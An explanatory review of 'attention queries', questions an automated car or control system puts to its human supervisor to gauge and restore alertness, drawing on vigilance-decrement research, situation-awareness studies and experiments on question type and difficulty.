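# Attention Queries: Prompting a Human Supervisor to Stay Alert Without Wearing Them Out

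## What an attention query is and what it is for

An attention query is a question that an automated system asks its human supervisor even though it does not need the answer. It is meant to check whether the supervisor is paying attention, and to bring their attention back if it has drifted. The usual example comes from *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, a University of California, Berkeley study by Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues. An automated car drives through an area where most intersections have stop signs. It approaches a partly hidden sign, which its perception software identifies with high confidence. The car could stop without the driver's help, but its screen may still ask the driver what the object is, because the software may fail on the next sign. The car would then need a correct answer within seconds from someone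 who may be busy with a phone.

Most research on attention queries concerns cars, but the need to keep a supervisor alert arises wherever a machine does the routine work and a human has to step in at short notice, as in control rooms, drone operations and the oversight of software agents.

### Three kinds of prompt

The supervisor is the person who oversees an automated system and must step in when it needs help. In the example this is the driver, who may not be steering. A handoff is the moment when the system passes a decision or full control to the supervisor. Some handoffs are quite small. In the "perception hand-off" that Pant and colleagues study, the driver only names an object while the car keeps steering and braking by itself.

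A handoff request is a question or demand that the system makes because it does need the person. If the software had failed to make out the stop sign, the same question on the same screen would have been a handoff request, and the car would have used the answer to decide whether to stop. Pant and colleagues call this an "environment query", since something outside the car triggers it. A request that gives the person full control is commonly called a "takeover request". FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives an example in which a car driving itself in congested freeway traffic meets emergency responders who are sending everyone to the exit after a serious crash, and asks the person in the driver's seat to take over.

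An attention reminder is a warning that goes off when sensors indicate that the supervisor has stopped paying attention. For example, a car might sound a chime when a dashboard camera detects that the driver has been looking down for several seconds. The driver can stop the chime just by looking up, without answering a question, and the car gets no other evidence that the driver is paying attention again.

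An attention query resembles a handoff request in form and an attention reminder in purpose. Unlike with a handoff request, the system doesn't need the answer, but a driver may be unable to tell the difference. In the Berkeley design, the two look the same. Pant and colleagues add the rule that an attention query may appear only when no real request is on the screen, and that a real request displaces an attention query. Without that rule, an attention query might delay a question the car needs answered.

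### Why one question both measures and changes attention

For Pant and colleagues, an attention query is meant both to estimate the driver's attention and to influence it, and it is hard to do one without the other. To name the sign, a driver reading a message has to look up, find the sign, recognise it and press a key. The speed and correctness of the answer are evidence of where the driver's attention was when the question appeared. But by the time the answer arrives, the driver has looked at the road, so the car's measurement is already out of date. A slow answer suggests that the driver was distracted a moment ago and is perhaps less distracted now.

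Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a glance which follows a question is weaker evidence of attention than a spontaneous one, so an estimate of attention has to account for what the car did just before. In Feng's example, a driver is watching a film as the car nears unfamiliar roadworks. The car asks the driver to pause the film and look at the road, and the driver looks up briefly and says they are ready. The driver may have understood the scene or may only have done as the car asked. The reply may mean that the driver can take control, trusts the car, or is simply willing to cooperate, and a camera would record the same gaze in each case.

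Both jobs also require a question that the person can't answer without looking at the situation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that a classic way to make control-room operators attend to a steady process was to have them log its readings, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A question that the driver can answer by habit will fail in the same way. The car will also wrongly raise its estimate of the driver's attention, because the answer was quick and correct.

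### Where the idea came from

The Berkeley group's idea of asking in order to learn came from earlier work on a different problem. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) wanted an automated car to work out whether the driver of a nearby car was attentive or distracted. Most earlier methods had the car watch the driver and update its estimate, but on an empty stretch of highway an attentive driver and a distracted one may behave identically. So Sadigh and colleagues let the car act in ways that would make the two behave differently, such as edging into the other driver's lane, braking slightly in front of them, or inching forward at an intersection.

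The calculation behind this is short. The car holds a belief, meaning a probability for each state the driver may be in, and after every reaction it multiplies each probability by how likely that reaction would be in that state, then rescales so that the total is one. Take some invented numbers. The car starts at 50% for "attentive", and an attentive driver would slow down for a nudge nine times in ten, a distracted one only once in ten. If the driver slows, the belief in "attentive" rises to 90%. Had the car stayed in its lane, both sorts of driver would have carried on, and the belief would have stayed at 50%. To choose between actions, the planner scores each by the uncertainty it should remove, plus a weighted term for ordinary driving goals such as avoiding collisions:

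score = H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × (driving reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit at fifty-fifty and about 0.47 bits at ninety-ten, so the nudge in the example gains roughly half a bit. The weight λ sets how much driving well counts relative to gaining information.

Sadigh and colleagues tested this on eight people aged 21 to 26 in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator, telling them either to watch the road or to play a game on a phone. For both groups, the probing car estimated the driver's attention more accurately than the car that only watched. It also backed off when the driver turned out to be distracted, for instance by returning to its own lane. This is limited evidence, and the study measured only whether the car's estimate was right, which Sadigh and colleagues say is not the end goal.

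The more important limit is that Sadigh and colleagues modeled the driver's state as fixed for the whole encounter, so a distracted driver stayed distracted however often the car nudged. They acknowledged that the state might change over time and that probing might itself alter it, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. If the state is fixed, a probe is useful only for the information it provides, and a car that is already sure the driver is distracted has no reason to probe. Pant and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their model (a POMDP, a way of planning when the true state is hidden), attention drifts from moment to moment and a question can raise it, so the car has the most reason to ask when it is sure its driver is distracted. Because attention drifts, an answer from ten minutes ago is weak evidence of the driver's current state, and the car may have to ask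 again.

### Who must watch and who must respond

How much attention a system can require of a person depends on which tasks it leaves to them. For cars, the common scale of automation is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for attention queries.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the person must supervise constantly, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education chart of the levels. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". The driver may therefore get no handoff request and have to notice the problem unaided.

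At Level 3 the person doesn't have to watch the road but must drive when the car requests it. The standard's term for this person is "fallback-ready user". According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), such a user must be able to drive and must be receptive to both requests and evident vehicle failures. (DDT stands for "dynamic driving task", roughly the work of driving.) An attention query at this level interrupts something the car has allowed the person to do, such as watching a film.

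A Level 4 car will not require anyone to take over. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that the 2021 revision of the standard allows some alerts to people inside the vehicle and defines the work of remote assistants. But safety at Level 4 cannot depend on anyone responding, so there is less reason to test a passenger's attention.

A level of driving automation describes the role a person is supposed to play. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. Attention queries exist because people don't always do what their role requires. Pant and colleagues first aimed their method at Levels 3 and 4. The later version of their paper extends it to Level 2, where the driver must watch the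 road continuously and lapses are the most dangerous.

### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

A driver can be wide awake, with eyes on the road, and still not be ready for a handoff. A handoff requires situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) applies this definition, from Mica Endsley (1995), to drivers. The three levels build on one another. At the stop sign, a driver perceives a red shape at the roadside, comprehends that it is a stop sign and that it applies to this car, and projects that the van on the crossing road will pull out because its driver expects the car to stop. The question "What is this?" tests the first level and part of the second, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the driver has noticed the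 van.

People who hand a task to a machine tend to lose this awareness, which researchers call the "out-of-the-loop" problem. Merat and colleagues classify drivers by whether they physically control the vehicle and whether they monitor the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues regard these states as points on a continuum.

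Bainbridge explained why this is a problem four decades ago, mostly with chemical and power plants in mind. Operators keep a mental picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions they have already worked out rather than raw readings, and this picture takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry has no time to do this and must act on very little information. Skill also fades. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner, when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. Telling people to watch more carefully does not help, because attention to a display on which little happens declines within about half an hour.

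An attention query can bring a driver's eyes back to the road and update a small part of what they know about the situation, but it does nothing for their steering skill. This is one argument for the perception handoff, which asks the driver to recognise one object without taking over the controls. When the driver has to take over all of the driving, a recent correct answer about a sign is much weaker evidence that they will cope.

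For Level 3, Merat and colleagues say that if the driver's only duty is to respond to a request, monitoring is useful only for checking that the driver is present and receptive, for instance awake and able to hear the alert. Such a driver is out of the loop by design. Merat and colleagues add that, in practice, the car may need to keep the driver on the loop anyway to be sure of a response. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether a Level 3 car should ask its driver about road signs or only confirm that the driver is awake.

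The problem extends beyond driving. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts self-control, including the ability to stay focused on the task, among the conditions for effective oversight of any AI system. Its example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. A supervisor whose mind has wandered may fail to intervene even with all the necessary controls.

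### The trade-off

The reason to ask attention queries is that a better-prepared supervisor responds better. In the Berkeley group's web experiment, distracted people answered real requests about 7% faster when an attention query had come just before. But every question takes time and attention, some of which the person may need for the road, and a long run of questions without consequence teaches people to answer without thinking. Feng's general condition for a worthwhile question is that its expected contribution to the driving decision must exceed the attention and time it takes.

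The value of a question depends largely on how likely a handoff is before the question's effect wears off. Suppose a car needs its driver once in a hundred hours, at unpredictable moments, and a question makes the driver more alert for one minute. A question at a random moment then has about one chance in 6,000 of being followed by a handoff in time, and the benefit in that one case would have to outweigh the nuisance of all the others. The chance is much higher if the car can tell that it is nearing a stretch of road where its software often fails. The answer itself also has some value, since a car that finds its driver distracted can slow down or request a handoff earlier.

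Attention queries can also reduce trust. Bainbridge discusses the suggestion that designers should keep operators alert by giving them more to detect, but warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to do so, because operators will stop trusting the system. An attention query involves no failure, but a driver whose car keeps asking about plain stop signs, in the same words it uses when it is really uncertain, could reasonably conclude that it cannot recognise stop signs.

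Drivers may tolerate some queries. Sadigh and colleagues had left open whether people would accept being probed, and when Pant and colleagues surveyed 56 people online, 45 preferred that their car ask non-critical questions if these could help them respond faster and more accurately in a critical situation. However, the survey question included this benefit, and it is much easier to agree to queries in a survey than to keep answering them on a commute.

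A designer therefore has several decisions to make, roughly in this order. The first is how long the supervisor can go without a prompt before attention fades too far. The designer then decides what to ask, through which channel, and how to test whether asking improves the next response. After that, the designer needs a way to estimate attention between prompts and a rule for when to ask, and must decide how heavily that rule should penalise over-querying, meaning asking so often that the burden outweighs the gain. Finally, the designer decides when the system should slow down, give work back or stop instead of asking again, and how to check, after months and years of use, that people still think before they answer.

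## How quickly a supervisor's attention fades

In most laboratory tasks, people watching for rare events miss more of them as time goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and at least half of it usually occurs within the first 15 minutes. Attention queries that begin after half an hour would therefore come too late for many people. The decline is steep in some tasks and almost absent in others, so a designer also needs to know what causes it.

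### Mackworth's clock test

Research on how attention fades began with British airborne radar observers in the Second World War, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and watched their screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to the National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

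In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second. About once every two minutes it took a double step, which the participant had to report. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break. According to the National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. The people who took the break recovered completely.

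Two other groups also watched the clock for two hours. In one, people were also waiting for instructions by telephone. Only one message came, after an hour, and it encouraged them to try harder. Having to wait for it made them worse at the clock overall, but their detection rose sharply when it arrived. The other group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned this group in advance to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. The telephone message resembles an attention query, but it came only once and required no answer about the clock.

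Mackworth could also reduce or remove the decline by telling people how well they were doing, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field (Klein and Feltmate, 2025).

Other researchers have since found the same decline in many kinds of tasks. The National Academies review cites an analysis by Teichner (1974) in which at least half of the decline occurred in the first 15 minutes of the watch, and the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, it can appear within the first few minutes. A planner that models attention as falling at a constant rate will therefore send its first query too late.

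### What makes the decline steeper

The largest meta-analysis that Klein and Feltmate discuss is by See and colleagues (1995), who pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from something that resembles one, fell in the great majority of conditions. The average fall between the first and last part of a watch was 0.73, in units of the random variation left in the data, and the median was 0.55. By the usual standards of psychology this is a medium to large effect, though it can't be converted directly into missed hazards per hour.

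How quickly attention fades depends largely on the event rate, which is the number of things a person has to inspect each minute, whether or not they turn out to be signals. According to the National Academies review, people detect fewer signals, respond more slowly and decline faster at higher event rates, even when the proportion of signals stays constant. See and colleagues found that the type of judgement also matters. When people had to compare each sight or sound with a remembered standard, such as when judging whether a tone was slightly louder than usual, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at 5 events a minute to about 1.0 at 60. When everything they needed for a sensory comparison was in front of them at once, a faster rate made the loss slightly smaller. By this measure, supervising a self-driving car in a busy town, where the driver checks every side road, is a different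 task from supervising the same car on an empty motorway.

People detect more signals, and detect them faster, when signals are common. Klein and Feltmate summarise one explanation from Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies. Observers begin by expecting more signals than there are, and they become less willing to report one as they learn the true rate. If this is right, people who supervise a reliable system gradually learn not to expect problems.

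People who start with many signals also do better later on, however frequent the later signals are, according to the National Academies review. This finding doesn't support attention queries, because a query prompts the driver to respond. Answering it gives the driver no practice in noticing a hazard unprompted, and no reason to think that such hazards are common.

Studies disagree about how the complexity of a monitoring task affects the decline in attention. Jerison had people watch three displays at once and found a decline from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. The second result should worry designers of control rooms and drone-fleet consoles, because a supervisor whose performance stays level for hours may have been missing signals from the start.

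### Watching a car drive itself

Monitoring an automated car has the main features of a vigilance task, since the driver spends a long time watching for rare and unpredictable events. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether drivers' performance declines as it does in other vigilance tasks. Participants watched for road hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly by the end, and they rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

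In a follow-up, the researchers varied how demanding the monitoring was. Drivers' ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that participants had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at intersections from those that had stopped dangerously and were intruding into their lane, a hazard the simulated car did not detect. He attributed the decline to how much attention this task demanded. In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), DeLucia concluded that the known difficulty of monitoring over time seems to extend to monitoring an automated car.

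The 30% loss averages three-quarters of a percent per minute over the drive, though the older laboratory results suggest that more of it comes early. Both experiments come from one research group, and both required a fresh judgement at intersection after intersection, so the event rate was presumably fairly high. They are a reasonable guide to Level 2 driving in town, where there is plenty to check.

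Drivers on a quiet road can develop a different problem, passive fatigue, in which they become sleepy and disengaged because they have too little to do. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving to induce this state before testing takeover requests that combined a beep with a peppermint scent. Their 18 participants only had to watch the road. The experiment compared types of reminder under the same monotony and did not compare tired drivers with fresh ones, so it doesn't show how quickly attention declines. Wang and colleagues also caution that 20 minutes may not put everyone in the same physiological state, and that a sleepiness rating does not measure situation awareness or readiness to steer. The difference between the two kinds of fatigue matters for a query schedule because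 a driver worn out by checking intersections may need less to do, while a drowsy one may need waking.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Forty minutes is short compared with a working shift. The best evidence on longer periods comes from a four-hour experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in detail in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010). Thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software did most of the planning and prompted the supervisor to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, phones and internet access, as bored operators in a real control room might. Each received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

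Hart coded the video recordings second by second. On average, people gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22%, for example by eating while watching, and gave the screen no attention for the remaining 44%. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. This decline was much slower than in the clock test, but Mackworth counted missed signals among people who had nothing to do but watch, whereas Hart recorded where people chose to look when they had a book and a phone within reach.

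Prompting people every 10 minutes instead of every 30 did not make them measurably busier overall. The required work took up less than 2% of their time, but all three groups were busy for about 11% of it, mostly because they gave themselves extra tasks such as additional searches and replanning. These were prompts to do real work, and being busy is not the same as being attentive, but a designer should not assume that tripling the number of queries will triple their effect.

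The extra activity was not always harmless either. Busier people found and destroyed targets faster, but each additional percentage point of time spent busy went with a drop of about 0.6 points in the share of time the vehicles tracked their targets, because the supervisors were interfering with a job the software did better alone. The simulated command centre also sent chat questions about the mission, which were similar to attention queries, and busier people answered them less accurately (a correlation of −0.50). This correlation can't show that activity caused the errors, because the study had only 30 participants and didn't experimentally control how busy they were.

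Distraction did not always lead to poor performance either. In their published analysis of the same experiment, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues report that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The runner-up, who finished only 1% behind the winner, was distracted for almost a third of the session but returned to the screen often enough to help the automation when necessary. Cummings and colleagues conclude that switching attention at the right times can manage boredom, though they leave the best frequency and length of the switches to future work. For supervisors who don't do this by themselves, a designer could try scheduling queries to bring their attention back often enough, without having to hold it for four hours.

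### Added load or useful reminder

Researchers have argued about the cause of the decline since Mackworth, and the answer affects whether we should expect a query to help. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, a 2025 paper, researchers usually divide the explanations into two groups. The first group holds that watching is hard work that draws on limited mental resources, which run down with continuous use and recover with rest. The other holds that watching is too easy, and the monotony makes people disengage and lets their minds wander.

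Ariga and Lleras (2011) suggest in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* that people gradually lose hold of a task's goal, much as they stop noticing a constant sound. They call this "goal habituation". Briefly setting the goal aside and then returning to it should keep it active.

Each explanation implies something different about asking a driver to name a road sign:

- If resources run down, the question is one more demand. It offers no recovery, and it should do the most harm when it calls on the same abilities as the monitoring. Looking for a sign and recognising it does exactly that.
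- If monotony is the problem, almost any interruption should help, including a beep that means nothing.
- If the goal fades, a brief switch to something unrelated should help. A question about the road may not, because the driver never leaves the goal of watching the road.

Under the goal-habituation account, the question most likely to refresh a driver's attention would be unrelated to the road, so it would be nearly useless for measuring attention to driving. A question about a road sign might still refresh attention by reminding the driver of their task, but Ariga and Lleras did not test that.

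None of this applies neatly to a driver absorbed in a phone. They aren't watching the road at all, so monitoring is neither tiring them nor becoming routine. A query to them is a call to look up, and we can't use the evidence on the vigilance decrement to judge how well it works.

Studies of automation give some support to both views. The drivers Greenlee studied found monitoring stressful, which fits the view that it is hard work, while the supervisors Hart studied had so little to do that they made up extra tasks. Klein and Feltmate think that no single explanation will ever account for all the data, and that several causes often operate at once.

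### The dispute over brief interruptions

According to the University of Illinois' *Give Me a Break* (2011), Ariga and Lleras tested their idea on 84 people, who were divided into four groups and worked on a repetitive computer task for about an hour. In the critical comparison, people memorised some digits and then watched a display. Performance dropped steeply among those who recalled the digits only at the end, but not among those who had to recall them at two points along the way. If this holds generally, a designer could prevent the vigilance decrement with a couple of trivial questions per hour.

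Helton and Russell (2012) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*. They gave 498 people a visual vigilance task, adding brief task switches for some and meaningless cues for others. Every group declined to about the same extent in both sensitivity and speed. Their statistical analysis gave substantial support for the absence of an effect, rather than just failing to find one. The interruptions also did not change how often people reported thinking about something else. This counts against both the monotony explanation and goal habituation.

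Helton and Russell (2015), *Rest is best*, then compared several kinds of interruption. In the larger of its two experiments, 521 students watched small ovals flash up 50 times a minute and pressed a key when one appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After about three and a half minutes, the task was interrupted for just under two minutes and then resumed. The table gives sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

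| During the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, with a countdown | 0.860 | 0.913 | −12 ms |
| Remembered letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | +4 ms |
| Watched for a letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | +25 ms |
| Remembered the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 | +18 ms |
| Carried on with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | +41 ms |

Only rest produced a clear improvement. Remembering letters, which has the least in common with judging positions, came second, and continuing without a break came last. Resource theory had predicted this order except for the two middle places. Helton and Russell think monotony can't easily explain the pattern, since a rest with a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a memory game. They concede that the tasks may also have differed in overall difficulty.

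There are reasons for caution about the 2015 experiments. Klein and Feltmate describe a flaw in A′, the measure of sensitivity they used. In simulations, A′ falls when people merely become more reluctant to respond, even if they can see as well as before. The response times also support the finding, though, so it does not rest on A′ alone. The session lasted only about seven minutes, at a pace few supervisors ever face. The differences are also small in practical terms, since a car at motorway speed travels little more than a metre in 41 milliseconds, whereas a handoff takes seconds.

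Jenkins (1958), whose work Klein and Feltmate also review, interrupted people for 30 seconds every 5 minutes while they watched a version of Mackworth's clock and pressed buttons in response to occasional lights. The interruptions markedly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of responses. But 30 seconds is long enough to count as a rest, so resource theory can explain this result too.

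On balance, Helton and Russell have the stronger evidence. A designer should not count on an occasional question to restore a tired supervisor's ability to detect signals, and a real break will help more when fatigue is the problem. A query may still be useful because it makes the supervisor look at the right place at that moment. How useful it is depends on why people miss signals.

### Measuring the decline in one's own task

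A designer can measure the decline by planting known events in a simulated or recorded session, dividing it into blocks, and comparing them. The first block should be short, perhaps five minutes, because a 20-minute baseline would already contain most of the loss. Shalev points out that an average over the whole session hides how performance changes.

Most researchers stop at the proportion of events detected, the time taken to respond, or both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review from 2025, criticises the field for relying too heavily on such measures. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the difficulty. A person may detect fewer signals because they can no longer tell signals from non-signals so well, or because they have become more reluctant to report one. The detection rate is the same in both cases. To separate them, the designer also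 has to count false alarms, the occasions when someone reports a signal that isn't there. The standard formulas are:

sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a higher c means the observer is more reluctant to report a hazard. As an invented example, suppose a supervisor starts with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of 0. An hour later the hit rate is 70%. If false alarms have dropped to 2%, d′ is still about 2.6 and c has risen to about 0.8, so the supervisor can tell hazards from harmless events as well as before but is more reluctant to report them. If false alarms have instead risen to 30%, c is still 0 and d′ has fallen to about 1.0, so the supervisor can no longer reliably tell hazards from harmless events.

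A third possibility is that the person has stopped looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate cite McCarley and Yamani (2021), who presented signals of varying strength. Someone who misses even the most obvious signals was probably not attending, whatever their sensitivity or caution. McCarley and Yamani found all three problems in their data. When another group applied the method to a large existing dataset, they found that lapses of attention better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

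This is encouraging for attention queries, because they are best suited to fixing lapses. It is less clear how a question would help someone who is watching the road but can no longer tell a parked van from one about to pull out.

In practice supervisors raise few false alarms, which makes the formulas unreliable. A false-alarm rate already near zero can barely fall further, so growing caution looks like a loss of sensitivity. A designer can plant some near misses, such as a car that has stopped close to the lane without entering it, along with a few hazards that anyone watching would notice. But Jerison objected decades ago that an experimenter who manipulates people into false alarms may remove the features that make watching difficult.

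Response speed can be used to measure attention without relying on false alarms. Jenkins found that people were best at spotting the clock's double steps, and made the fewest false reports, when they were responding quickly to the lights. This is some of the most direct support for using the answer to one question as evidence about attention to something else. However, the lights were part of the participants' job from the start, and no message told them to look.

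Even careful laboratory measurements may not apply on the road or in the control room. Mackworth's participants had roughly 30 signals an hour. A driver who has to step in once in a hundred hours gets about one three-thousandth as many. People detect rare signals less well than common ones, so a test full of planted hazards will tend to make supervisors look better than they are. Most experiments also take away the phone, which accounts for much of the inattention in Hart's study and in ordinary life. They start with rested volunteers, often students, and end after an hour or so. Some differences could instead make attention decline more steeply in the laboratory than in real work, particularly the rapid stream of events that many experimenters use to produce results quickly.

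The best check is to run the real system without queries, for as long as people will use it and with their usual distractions available, and to plant only as many events as the statistics require. Until those data exist, the 15-minute figure is a sensible latest time for the first query to someone whose only job is to watch. Time on task is a poor guide for someone who is free to do other things. Hart's supervisors were inattentive for almost half the session because they had something more interesting to do, and a driver with a phone may stop watching in the first minute.

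## Choosing what the prompt asks and how it is presented

A designer who knows roughly when attention will fade still has to decide what to ask the supervisor and how to present it. The supervisor could be asked to take an action, answer a question about the scene or solve an unrelated puzzle. The designer also has to choose a channel for the prompt, a deadline for the response and a rule for what happens afterward. Few researchers have tested these choices on attention queries themselves, so much of the evidence has to come from research on handoff requests and attention reminders.

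### An action, a question about the scene or a puzzle

The simplest prompt is a request for an action, such as touching the steering wheel. The driver doesn't have to read anything, and their hands are already on the wheel if they need to take over. But a driver can touch the wheel while looking at a phone, and some learn to satisfy a steering sensor without paying any attention. The touch shows that someone is awake and within reach of the wheel, which may be enough for a Level 3 car.

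An action is better evidence of attention if the person has to aim it at something in the scene. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, cite an air traffic control experiment by Pop and colleagues (2012) in which people had to find and click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. The usual decline in vigilance disappeared.

Mishler and Chen compared questions about the driving scene with unrelated ones. Their 117 participants, averaging about 20 years old, watched a 45-minute video of a drive in a partly automated car and responded whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. One group heard occasional questions about the road, which they could answer only by scanning the scene. Another heard general-knowledge questions, and a third heard none. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly, but the decline was milder in the general-knowledge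 group than in the other two.

Mishler and Chen conclude that monotony and drained mental resources both contribute to this result. Monotony alone should have made both kinds of question helpful, and drained resources alone should have made both harmful. On their account, a general-knowledge question relieves the boredom without adding to the visual load.

Everyone in the experiment had been told to watch the road, though. A driver absorbed in a phone can name the capital of Peru without looking up, but has to at least glance at the road to answer a question about it. Unrelated questions therefore suit a bored driver who is still watching the road, while questions about the scene are better for one who may have stopped watching.

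Puzzles can also help tired drivers stay alert. In *Alertness maintaining tasks (AMTs) while driving*, twelve professional truck drivers completed five simulated drives: one with no extra task, one with music and one with each of three tasks meant to keep them alert. Trivia questions kept their driving from getting worse and raised their alertness, as measured by heart-rate variability. A simple reaction-time task was the least demanding, but it made the drivers sleepier. A working-memory task made them slower and more tired, and they thought it harmed their driving. Most preferred the trivia. In a second experiment, trivia again improved driving and made the time seem to pass faster, but the benefit ended when the questions stopped.

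*A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness* (2014) extended this work to a 90-minute monotonous drive and used recordings of brain activity to check that the drivers were more alert as well as driving better. However, the drivers in these trivia and verbal-task experiments were steering themselves, so they had more to do than someone supervising a car.

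Mishler and Chen point out that the extra tasks that helped drivers were mostly infrequent and did not overlap with driving, while the harmful ones tended to be continuous and to load working memory. It is still unclear whether brief puzzles help, since Helton and Russell found no benefit from short task switches in the laboratory.

### How demanding a scene question should be

*Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022), a study from Delft University of Technology, gives the most detailed comparison of easy and hard scene questions. Eight people supervised a simulated sector of upper airspace while software did all the controlling. The questions were meant to keep them engaged, not to measure their awareness. About every 100 seconds, a window beside the radar screen showed a yes-or-no question, which they had 30 seconds to answer. The window also showed a countdown bar and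 a running tally of right and wrong answers, with unanswered questions counted as wrong.

The questions followed the three levels of situation awareness:

- Perception: is a particular aircraft of the heavy type?
- Comprehension: will a particular aircraft enter the sector within the next few minutes?
- Projection: does one aircraft need to overtake another to avoid a further conflict with a third?

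Every participant worked with a low-level mix (perception and comprehension) and a high-level mix (comprehension and projection). With each mix, the automation failed once after 7 minutes and once after 29. An alarm then sounded, the questions stopped, and the participant had to direct the traffic by hand and resolve four conflicts between aircraft.

High-level questions took longer to answer. Participants also rated their workload from 0 to 100 every two minutes. The ratings jumped when they had to take over, but the jump was smaller after 29 minutes of high-level questions. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions had prepared people for the takeover.

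The benefit did not clearly extend to controlling the aircraft. No two aircraft came within the 5-nautical-mile limit in any condition. The level of the questions had no significant effect on the smallest distance between aircraft, how long the collision alert was active, or how many heading and speed commands people gave. The alert tended to be active for less time after high-level questions, especially after a late failure, but with eight participants this could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues note that the questions addressed only what people knew and gave them no practice in controlling aircraft.

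The experiment can't show that asking questions is better than asking none, because every condition included them. Hard questions may also have reduced the jump in workload only by making the supervising more demanding, without making the takeover any easier. The participants were university staff and students, not professional controllers, and the task was much simplified. All aircraft flew at the same altitude, nobody used a radio, and the simulation ran at double speed.

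Kim and colleagues have doubts about using the tool in real control rooms because they say it is distracting and does not help people understand the automation. They suggest it may be more valuable in training, where the questions could direct trainees to the information that matters. The questions seemed both more useful and more annoying to participants who experienced an early failure first than to the others.

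For now, a stronger reason than this result to ask high-level questions is that a handoff requires people to foresee what happens next.

### Wording the question so that guessing shows

In the Delft experiment, participants said that some of the demanding, high-level questions were unclear and that they had guessed the answers. Kim and colleagues think this may explain why the number of correct answers didn't differ between conditions, and they conclude that this number was not a good measure of awareness. One of their example questions is whether a conflict will become critical in "approximately" a given number of minutes. A supervisor who has worked out the exact time could still be unsure how to answer.

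A yes-or-no format makes guessing hard to detect. A run that ended in a failure included only four questions. Someone who guessed on all four would get two right on average, and at least three right about 31% of the time.

The number of possible answers also determines how much the system learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts at 50% for "attentive", that an attentive person answers correctly nine times in ten, and that an inattentive person guesses at random. The same calculation that the car used to interpret a nudge gives these results:

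| Possible answers | Belief in "attentive" after a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 17% |
| 4 | 78% | 12% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

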